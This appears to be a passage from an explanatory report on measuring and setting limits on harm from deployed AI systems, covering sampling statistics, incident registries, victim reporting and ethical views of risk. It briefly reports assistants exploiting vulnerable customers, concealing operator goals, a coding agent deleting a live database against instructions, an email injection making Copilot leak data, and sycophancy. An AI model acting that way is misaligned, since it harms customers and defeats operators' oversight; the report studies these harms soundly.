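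The operator's basic instruction named only the option to promote, so the models that exploited vulnerable customers did so without being told to. But GPT-5.4-mini promoted the option in 31% of replies without targeting vulnerable customers, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly promoted it at all.

An operator that games a limit may need to be penalized, while a side effect calls for a change in training. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers audit and report the mix of users they train on, because that mix determined how readily their model took people's side.

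But intent is hard to establish from conversations. Jiang and colleagues' best detector, given the customer's message and the reply, told exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk with 83% accuracy. Detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling whether the operator had set a goal when the assistant had been told to hide it. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data helped considerably. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so auditors could look up the intent instead of inferring it. A limit on harm to customers in financial trouble would apply whether or not anyone intended the harm.

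## What data can show whether a limit is met, and for whom?

A limit for a small group, such as customers in financial trouble, is harder to check than a limit on the average because the group supplies less data. An operator may have millions of conversations to test an average but only a few hundred from any one person.

### The rule of three

Suppose an operator checks n conversations and finds no harm. If each conversation independently has a chance p of harm, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the operator can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

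Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations without a failure. If a group accounts for 1% of conversations, only about 3,000 of those will come from its members, which is enough to show only that the group's rate is below 1 in 1,000. A random sample would need about 30 million conversations to include 300,000 from the group. An operator could sample the group directly, but only if it knows who belongs to it.

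For one user with 500 clean conversations, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 600 times the limit. At 10 conversations a month, this user would take 2,500 years to reach 300,000.

Take again the service with 1 million users and 100 deployments, and suppose the operator checks every step for a month and finds no harm. The same clean month supports very different conclusions, even if harm is independent across the units in each row:

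| Unit | Clean units | Upper bound on harm rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200 million | 0.015 per million |
| Conversations | 10 million | 0.3 per million |
| Conversations of a group with 1% of users | 100,000 | 30 per million |
| Users | 1 million | 3 per million |
| Deployments | 100 | 3% |
| Conversations of one user | 10 | 26% |

There is even less data on failures with a common cause, such as a faulty update. A company that has released 30 updates without a serious fault can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one update in ten has such a fault, even if people exchanged billions of messages with each version.

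Waymo's record of 50 million miles without a fatal crash is still consistent, by the rule of three, with a true rate about three times the human one. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. The British government did not set a numerical target, partly for lack of data.

A single failure during testing greatly increases the number of runs needed to verify a limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of trained control systems, requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. An evaluator who plans 45 runs should not extend the test to 77 after seeing a failure, because this gives the system a second chance to pass. With that extension, a system that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass 14.5% of the time, instead of the intended 10%.

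The evidence required also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. The regulator should approve a release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the regulator starts from even odds, reaching that threshold takes at least 915 clean tests for a harm rate of 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Existing testing practice can easily handle 915 tests, but not 92,097.

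How much a clean result shows also depends on how well the evaluator looks for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If a classifier misses half of all harmful conversations, finding none in n conversations puts the upper bound on the harm rate at about 6/n instead of 3/n.

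### Why clustered data count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but conversations with one user tend to resemble each other, as do answers to one prompt. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. If a sample consists of equal clusters of m observations, and two observations in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would estimate the average equally well.

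*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that collected 9,000 answers from each model, 100 to each of 90 prompts. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 10.9, and the 9,000 answers would provide about as much information as 826 independent ones. If each prompt produced the same result every time, they would provide only as much as 90. Repeating prompts helps find failures that occur occasionally, but it provides little information about prompts outside the test.

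The same adjustment applies to users. Suppose an operator finds no harm in 300,000 conversations, 100 from each of 3,000 users. If the correlation between conversations of the same user is 0.05, these are worth about 50,000 independent conversations. The operator can then claim a harm rate below roughly 1 in 17,000, rather than the 1 in 100,000 that 300,000 independent conversations would support. The operator cannot estimate this correlation from a sample without failures, because every outcome is the same, and has to assume a value or take one from a similar test in which failures occurred.

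Sampling one conversation from each of 300,000 users would avoid the problem but would not show whether the same people suffer harm repeatedly. An operator therefore needs both a broad sample, to estimate the average, and the complete histories of some users, to measure how concentrated the harm is.

### Why no method can guarantee a rate for every individual

Conformal methods, such as those that set thresholds for an agent's actions, guarantee only an average error rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points. The doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Patients would prefer a guarantee that the predictions are right for 95% of people exactly like them.

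Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves a version of Lei and Wasserman's earlier result that no useful method can give everyone this guarantee without assumptions about the data. The theorem covers people whose exact combination of characteristics has zero probability of recurring, as when the records include continuous measurements. No amount of data will provide past cases that match such a person exactly. People who look almost identical may have had good outcomes, but without assumptions there is no way to rule out that this person is different. To keep the guarantee, the prediction must allow almost any outcome, which for a quantity such as blood pressure means a range with infinite expected length.

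The theorem does not apply when exactly the same case recurs often enough. As Vovk points out, a method can then ignore everyone else's data and still make precise predictions. A user with a long history might qualify, but only if their past and future conversations can be treated as repeated draws from the same source. Even then, by the rule of three, a strict limit would require a very long history.

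These proofs concern ranges and sets of predictions, not harm rates. But *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome of people with given characteristics. If the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, that average is the risk of harm for a person with those characteristics.

One way to protect every sufficiently large group is to set a much stricter limit on the average. Suppose a method predicts ranges that must contain the true value at least 95% of the time for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, including groups that nobody has listed. Ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall meet this requirement, because an average error rate of 0.5% permits at most 5% in a group of that size. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data's distribution, no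 method can meet it with substantially narrower ranges. For a harm limit of 0.1% in every group with at least 1% of users, the same approach would require an average of 0.001%.

Guarantees for groups listed in advance are more practical. An operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each group using only that group's past cases. If the limit is 0.1%, each group needs at least 999 cases. When groups overlap, a method by Barber and colleagues gives each person the widest range that any of their groups requires. This works well if the rules defining the groups are fairly simple relative to the amount of data, but the original difficulty returns if the rules can pick out almost any set of people.

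Assumptions can also make individual predictions possible. A common one is that risk changes smoothly, so people with similar characteristics have similar risks. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that strong individual guarantees are then possible as the amount of data approaches infinity. With a finite amount, the guarantee depends on the assumption, which may fail for an unusual user whose risk differs sharply from that of similar people.

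An operator can still limit the harm that each user actually suffers. If a limit allows a user five harmful replies a month, the operator can count them and suspend the service after the fifth. If a user has had 500 conversations with no detected harm, that is enough to comply with a limit on past harm, but it does not show that the user's future risk is below 1 in 100,000.

### The Agent Incident Registry

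Operators hold most of the data on how people use their systems, so outsiders often rely on public records of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public from 2022 to early September 2026. It draws on a search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merges duplicate reports.

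The registry counts harm as realised only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. One example is a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to make changes. The registry does not count as realised harm a demonstration that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

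By this definition, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. The main sample is limited to generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, and there the figure is 81 of 336 (24%). Neither percentage estimates how often agents cause harm. Kumar and colleagues explain that the overall share mainly reflects how cases become public:

| How the case became public | Records | Realised harm |
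|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share of records with realised harm would fall from 38% to 27%, but no one would be safer. The data also exclude agents that work properly and seldom include successful safeguards.

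The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. In the main sample, realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents describe real attacks or failures without an attacker, compared with 7 of the 83 about assistants. The remaining records in both groups are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve realised harm. The difference therefore does not show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous.

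The records are also clustered by website. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29% for the main sample's share. When Kumar and colleagues instead resampled all the records from each website together, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. This design effect implies that the 336 records are only about as informative as 50 independent ones. Removing the largest source, an independent research site, raises the share to 31%, and removing the ten largest raises it to 40%. Even the wider interval describes only uncertainty within this collection, not the risk of using an agent.

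The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark in which all 1,054 cases involve an attacker's instructions. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, such as agents running destructive commands, and this benchmark would not test for any of them. (The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

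### What incident counts can show without exposure

A public database can sometimes prove that a system has exceeded a limit on total harm, but it cannot prove that the system has met one. Twenty confirmed harms show that a limit of ten was exceeded, but ten known harms do not show that a limit of twenty was met, because others may not have been reported. One record may also cover many victims. The Agent Incident Registry gives a whole attack campaign a single record, however many people it affects, and legal definitions of an incident raise the same problem.

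A limit on a rate also requires exposure data. Lin and colleagues describe further problems with the crash reports that US regulators collect from driverless-car companies. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can learn about their cars' crashes. A company with better sensors and records could therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are equally safe.

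Medicine regulators face the same problem when patients report a side effect that did not appear in a drug's trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against estimating the side effect's frequency from the number of reports and recommends applying the rule of three to the trials instead. This can greatly overstate a rare risk. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the side effect, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million.

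*AI Harmonics* tries to measure the concentration of harm without exposure data. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from a public repository, each with a category of harm and one of nine affected groups. The researchers rank the groups by how severe they consider harm to each, from artists and content creators (1) to vulnerable groups (7), government (8) and the general public (9). They stress that the ranking is only illustrative and that users can choose their own.

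For each category of harm, they move up the ranking and plot the cumulative share of annotations on the horizontal axis against the rank, divided by nine, on the vertical axis. The score is the area under this curve. For M groups, the area simplifies to

score = (average rank of the affected groups − ½) ÷ M

The researchers interpret a high score as a sign that harm is concentrated among the most severely affected. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51.

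But an average rank does not show whether harm falls on few groups or many. If every annotation concerned artists, the score would be only 0.06, although all the harm would fall on one group. The score would rise to 0.94 if every annotation concerned the general public, although that is the largest group. The choice of ranking can also change the score. Political and economic harm would score 0.13 under the most favourable ranking and 0.86 under the least favourable.

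The order of the categories changed little when the researchers made up to five random swaps between adjacent groups in the ranking. The categories with the highest and lowest scores also stayed in place when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of the annotations. This is some evidence that the results do not depend on a few entries. However, harms are not missing from a public database at random. For example, journalists may be less likely to hear about harm to people who speak a minority language.

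The data also don't include the size of each group. Harms to human rights and civil liberties have 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users. If there were ten times as many users as people in vulnerable groups, the rate per person would be about ten times as high for vulnerable groups, but the score does not account for group size.

### Reports from the people affected

People's own reports can show that a group suffers excess harm even when nobody knows the total amount of harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience, even if they never used it, as with a chatbot user's relatives. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity could combine the reports over time and act when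 a pattern appears. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

One existing model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, whose administrators look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Individual customers may get an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in the complaints.

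Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a statistical test for finding groups with excess harm. It compares a group's share of reports with its share of the population. If the ratio of reports to harms is the same in the group as in the whole population, then

share of reports ÷ share of users = group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate

In the earlier example, Welsh speakers made up 1% of a chatbot's users but 505 of the 1,000 people harmed. If one in ten victims in each language reported the harm, Welsh speakers would send about half of the reports, which is about 50 times their share of users. This matches their actual relative risk (5.05% against an average of 0.1%). The operator can calculate this without knowing the number of conversations or the proportion of victims who report. But to tell whether the group is within its limit,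 the operator also needs the average rate of harm, which must come from another source.

After each new report, the test checks whether any group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. It requires stronger evidence to account for the repeated checks and the number of groups. Dai and colleagues tried it on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. Depending on the version of the test and the chosen factor, it identified men aged 18 to 29 as over-represented after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021. The versions whose error guarantee holds for any number of reports needed at least 61.

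This was a retrospective test, and the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had to combine separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine. Even so, the result suggests that a few dozen reports can be enough to identify a large difference.

If two groups suffer the same relative excess of harm, the test tends to identify the larger one first. For one version of the test, the proven upper limit on the number of reports needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the excess in the group's share of reports. A group a tenth as large with the same relative risk has a tenth of that excess, so its upper limit is about 100 times as high.

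Differences in reporting are a more serious weakness. If members of a group report up to 25% more often per harm than the population does, and the group is over-represented in reports by a factor of 1.75, its true relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. The operator has to assume the 25% or measure it separately, because it can't be calculated from the reports alone. Under-reporting can also hide harm. Suppose half of harmed English speakers report the harm, but only one in 100 harmed Welsh speakers does, perhaps because the form is in English. Welsh speakers would then send about 2% of reports, and their relative risk would appear to be 2 instead of 50.

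Some victims do not know that anything went wrong. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that the software made a mistake. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents say they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% say so and the rest do not answer, the evidence is much weaker.

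Dai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people may submit false reports to manipulate the result, or may find reporting too much trouble. Relying on social media complaints instead favours faults that are funny or shocking and affect almost everyone, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. A fault that affects only a small group may never attract enough attention. A developer that runs its own reporting system can ignore or conceal the findings, while an outside organisation may lack the money to keep its system running and the authority to make the developer act.

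But an operator can use reports to decide which users to check. If they suggest a problem among Welsh speakers, the operator can examine a random sample of those users directly. When 5.05% of them suffer harm each month, a month's conversations from 100 of them have a 99.4% chance of including at least one harmed user. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take far more data.

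## Should total harm or the worst-off person set the limit?

Two people with complete data on who suffers harm could still disagree about the limit. One might care only about total harm, while the other might want to protect whoever is harmed most, or to prevent disasters.

### Total harm and Goodall's pedestrians

On the total-harm view, the best policy has the lowest expected total harm, and an injury of a given severity counts the same whoever suffers it. Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that utilitarians treat risk this way, choosing the action with the greatest expected sum of well-being.

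Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, describes a case in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. A limit on total harm would permit this, because it saves 900 lives overall. Goodall thinks it may be unacceptable, because benefits to one class of road user should not come at the expense of another.

The case for the car is that refusing it would mean 900 more deaths, and each of the 1,000 occupants has as much at stake as each of the 100 pedestrians. The economist John Harsanyi gave a further argument for using total harm, summarised in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016). He argued that a planner should choose as people would if they wanted the best prospects for themselves but did not know who they would be. Someone equally likely to be anyone on the road is less likely to die if the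 car goes on sale.

But the total leaves out who the pedestrians are. Suppose 100 million people all drive and walk to the same extent. The car lowers each person's risk of dying as an occupant by 10 in a million and raises their risk of dying as a pedestrian by 1 in a million, so everyone gains. Now suppose that 1 million of these people never use cars, and that all 100 extra pedestrian deaths are among them. Their risk rises by 100 in a million, while the risk falls by about 10 in a million for each of the other 99 million. The car still saves 900 lives, so the two cases are equivalent under the total-harm view.

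A 2020 European Commission report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. This rule would prohibit the car in both cases, including the one in which everyone gains, because it protects pedestrians as a category. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) accepts the aim of reducing deaths and injuries but adds a principle of fair risk distribution, which rules out programming cars to systematically favor their own occupants over people in other vehicles.

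Buses resemble Goodall's car in some ways. In his US figures for 2008 to 2017, bus occupants died at about a nineteenth of the rate of car occupants per mile travelled, but buses killed twice as many people outside the vehicle per mile driven (1.6 per 100 million miles, against 0.8 for cars). The higher rate does not show that buses transfer risk to pedestrians, because one bus can replace many cars. Buses also drive slowly through crowded streets, and per hour of driving they killed slightly fewer people outside the vehicle than cars did.

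A limit on total harm to everyone affected best fits the total-harm view. A limit on average harm per mile or per conversation has the same effect only while the amount of use stays fixed.

### Justification to each person

If only total harm matters, enough small harms can outweigh a death. In one of Rüger's examples, we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare some number of other people a mild headache. On the total-harm view, we should let Ann die if enough people would otherwise get a headache.

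Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, avoids this result. It holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person, meaning that it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. We find the strongest individual complaint against each policy and choose the policy where that complaint is weakest. Nobody's headache is as serious as Ann's death, and the headaches cannot be added together, so we save Ann.

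Contractualists disagree about what counts as a complaint when harm is uncertain. Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that complaints depend on each person's prospects before anyone acts, which philosophers call the ex ante view. A complaint about a 0.1% risk of death is then only 0.1% as strong as a complaint about certain death. On the ex post view, complaints depend on the harm people end up suffering.

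Frick illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless we choose one of three vaccines. Rüger adds example scores for a child's well-being: 10 for full health, 8 for life with one paralysed leg and 0 for death.

| Vaccine | What happens | Each child's expected score | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 | 8 million |
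| 2 | Each child has an independent 0.1% risk of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 9.99 | 9.99 million |
| 3 | 1,000 children, whom we can identify now, will die and the rest stay healthy | 0 for those 1,000, 10 for the rest | 9.99 million |

The total-harm view ranks vaccines 2 and 3 equally and puts vaccine 1 last. Frick's view puts vaccine 2 first and vaccine 3 last, because the 1,000 identified children have an overwhelming complaint. The ex post view puts vaccine 1 first, because among a million children at least one child is practically certain to die under vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

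Frick's main argument is that if Ann were the only patient, we would choose vaccine 2 for her sake, because 9.99 is better than 8, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. We could therefore tell the family of any child who died that we had done what was best for that child, given what we knew. We could not say this if we had chosen vaccine 1. Rüger rejects Frick's view but admits to finding this argument very seductive.

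Frick's view supports an individual limit on risk, with the affected person as the unit. Under this view, whether Goodall's car is acceptable depends on how walking and driving are distributed. If everyone walks and drives equally, the car is in everyone's interest and nobody has a complaint against it. If a million people never use cars, each of them can complain of an extra risk of 100 in a million. The others could complain about a ban, but their complaints are weaker because each would lose a risk reduction of only about 10 in a million, so Frick's view favors the ban.

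Protecting the people with the strongest complaints can mean saving fewer lives. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. One cuts the risk of death for 1,000 people from 10% to 5% and saves 50 lives. The other cuts it for a million people from 0.1% to 0.09% and saves 100. Minimising total harm means choosing the second programme, but on Frick's view a person who stands to lose 5 percentage points of survival chance has a far stronger claim than one who stands to lose 0.01. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many cases of this kind, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

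### When we don't know who will be harmed

Rüger's main objection is that Frick's view gives moral importance to mere ignorance. Suppose we tested every child and found that a vaccine would fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault then destroyed the record of which ones. As far as anyone knows, each child has a 0.1% risk, so Frick's view permits the vaccine. If someone restored the record, Frick's view would forbid the vaccine, even though the same children would die in both cases.

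In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. We must let him shoot either at one box of ordinary glass, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass would stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages. Disfigurement lowers a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so each one's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, we should then let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change whom we save.

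A defender of Frick could reply that every hostage, asked in advance, would have chosen the same thing out of self-interest. But the objection matters for harm budgets, because an operator could weaken people's complaints by not finding out whom its system harms. Frick's partial answer is that there are justifiable limits to what we must spend on finding out, so he permits a vaccine when identifying the children it would fail is possible but very expensive. By that reasoning, an operator could not plead ignorance if a cheap check would have identified the victims.

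The ex post view avoids rewarding ignorance but struggles to permit ordinary risks, since almost any large vaccination programme or road network will kill somebody. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma: if contractualists count actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, but if they count only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

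Rüger still recommends an amended ex post view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes one that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. Another reason to look at outcomes is that victims seem to deserve compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why, because on that view a person harmed by a risk that was justifiable to everyone beforehand has no remaining complaint.

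The ex post view also uses the affected person as the unit, but it is based on the most harm that anyone actually suffers. It does not clearly favor or oppose Goodall's car. Someone will die with or without the car, so the strongest complaint is equally strong either way, and a contractualist needs another principle to choose.

### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the total-harm view also ignores whether people have a fair chance. Suppose Ann and Bob need a benefit equally, but only one of them can receive it. The total is the same whether we give it to Ann or toss a coin for it, so Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a chance too.

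Rheinberger and Treich describe experiments in which players divided money between themselves and others under risk. A significant share of players preferred equal chances, but one of the studies found that neither concern for chances nor concern for outcomes could alone explain their choices.

Giving people fair chances is a reason to prefer vaccine 2 to vaccine 3, but it doesn't require a new lottery each time someone learns the result of the last one. Suppose two vaccines would each fail for a different group of 1,000 unidentified children, and we pick one of the vaccines at random. If we then learn which children it will fail, Rüger argues, switching to the other vaccine would merely favour one group over the other arbitrarily.

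### Keeney's theorem

Spreading risk equally can make disasters more likely. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that, under certain assumptions, a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates the conflict with an example of two people. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each has an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does.

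The proof for two people is short. Let Ann's risk be p and Bob's be q, and keep p + q fixed so that the expected number of deaths doesn't change. If the risks are independent, the chances are:

- two deaths: pq
- one death: p + q − 2pq
- no deaths: 1 − (p + q) + pq

Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p and q, with a fixed sum. Making the risks more equal increases pq, the chance that both people die. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls by twice that amount. Anyone who always prefers more equal risks must therefore prefer a 50% chance of two deaths and a 50% chance of none to one certain death, while a person averse to catastrophe, in Keeney's sense, prefers the one certain death.

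The theorem assumes that a planner keeps the expected number of deaths fixed, values outcomes only by how many people die, and faces independent risks. Changing the last assumption can remove the conflict. All four arrangements below have one expected death:

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each has an independent risk | 50% | 50% | 25% |
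| A coin decides which one dies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A coin decides whether both die or neither does | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a coin decides which one dies, Ann and Bob have equal risks and cannot both die, so Diamond's concern for fair chances is compatible with preventing disasters. But someone who wants people to share the same fate would choose the last arrangement, which is the most catastrophic. If Ann and Bob were the only doctors in a remote village, as Stefánsson imagines, losing both could be far more than twice as bad as losing one. Equality can mean several things, some of them incompatible. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) analysed six conditions for equity between two people to find which ones are compatible.

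Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say that the theorem is less relevant to real catastrophes because it assumes independent risks. They extend it to dependent risks and derive conditions under which more correlation makes a situation more catastrophic.

Even when risks are independent, equalizing them usually conflicts only slightly with limiting disasters in a large population. The chatbot that harms 5.05% of its 10,000 Welsh-speaking users and 0.05% of the other 990,000 harms 1,000 people on average, with a standard deviation of 31.2. If everyone had the same 0.1% risk, the standard deviation would be 31.6. Since even a weak correlation between users can raise the standard deviation a hundredfold, common causes make disasters much harder to limit than equal risks do.

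Another reply is that a planner can care about more than the number of deaths. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler combine the number of deaths with the fairness of risks and outcomes in one model. The planner has to trade these aims against one another, but can consistently value all three.

### Is one large disaster worse than many small ones?

People's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. Rheinberger and Treich report that in Hammerton and colleagues' 1982 reply to Keeney, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, 100 of 118 respondents preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person out of 100 to an independent 1% risk for each of the 100. The independent risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people. If each person is equally likely to be the victim, everyone's risk is 1% under both options, so the answers suggest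 an aversion to larger losses but don't show that people would accept unequal risks to avoid them. In a later replication, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

Most of the evidence that Rheinberger and Treich collected points against catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results they list, 13 favour accepting the more catastrophic option, three favour avoiding it and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

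Some of these results may reflect a concern for fairness. In one study, 53 people had to allocate a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one chose equal risks. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, but equal risks raise the standard deviation of the number of deaths only from 2.96 to 3, so the choice is weak evidence of how people feel about disasters. All the surveys posed hypothetical choices.

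There can be good reasons to treat many deaths in one event differently from the same number of separate deaths, but those reasons can conflict. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But Rheinberger and Treich also recount an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective. Each person has a 25% risk however they divide up. Schelling would advise them to fly together, because if they fly separately, one is certain to die and the other three will grieve.

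The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the US population at the time. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein gives priority to the risk of losing 200 million because that loss would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. Someone who holds the total-harm view can agree if the total includes the damage to the survivors and their institutions.

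Contractualists may find it harder to give disasters priority. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asks how anyone could justify to a desperately poor person, whose child might die as a result, moving money from the Against Malaria Foundation to reducing existential risk. Suppose the money would lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million. Among 8 billion people, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but each person's claim is far weaker than that of a child with a substantial risk of dying from malaria.

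For a person averse to catastrophe, the natural unit is the event, with all the harm from a common cause counted together. A limit on each person's risk cannot guard against catastrophe, because everyone's risk can be tiny even when a single fault could harm them all.

### Where the views agree

The three months of chatbot failures, with 1,000 harmful steps each, are equally bad on the total-harm view if the steps are equally serious. Pattern B, in which 50 users suffered 20 harmful steps each, is the most objectionable on the ex post view. It is also the most objectionable on Frick's view if the operator could have identified those users beforehand at a reasonable cost. A person averse to catastrophe objects most to pattern C, in which 1,000 customers of one operator suffered harm on the same day.

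A repair that prevented some of these failures without causing others or taking away anything useful would be acceptable under all of these views. So would a redesign of Goodall's car that still saved the 1,000 lives but removed the extra danger to pedestrians. The total-harm view gives no reason to oppose an individual limit that adds nothing to total harm, and in a large population with independent risks, such a limit barely increases the chance of a disaster. The views conflict when protecting one person means more harm to others, as it does if nobody can redesign the car.

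## How can limits in several units be combined?

A single rule could limit total harm, harm to the worst-off person and the size of the largest disaster. People who disagree about which of these matters most could still accept it. Regulators in older industries have written such rules, with a different averaging unit for each limit.

### British limits on individual and societal risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* is a 2001 policy document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain. It describes three ways to decide how much risk to allow. An equity-based rule sets an upper limit on the risk to any person, whatever the benefits of the activity. A utility-based rule compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and sets no upper limit on risk. A technology-based rule requires state-of-the-art precautions regardless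 of cost, so a furniture maker might have to keep its workshop as clean as a medicine factory.

HSE combined the three. It normally rules out any activity whose risk is above an upper limit. Below that limit, the operator still has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, until it is so low that HSE would not usually ask for more. For deaths, the upper limits are:

| What the limit covers | Highest tolerable risk per year |
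|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| An accident at one major site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable at the lower boundary, which is 1 in a million per year for any individual. An operator can't treat the gap between the two boundaries as an allowance to use up, the way Google treats its error budget.

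HSE does not rely on population averages. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.51 million people in Great Britain each year, which is below the lower boundary. But some landlords had avoided paying for safety checks on gas heaters, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. If all the deaths had occurred among 1% of the population, that group's risk would have been about 1 in 15,000, or 66 times the lower boundary. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

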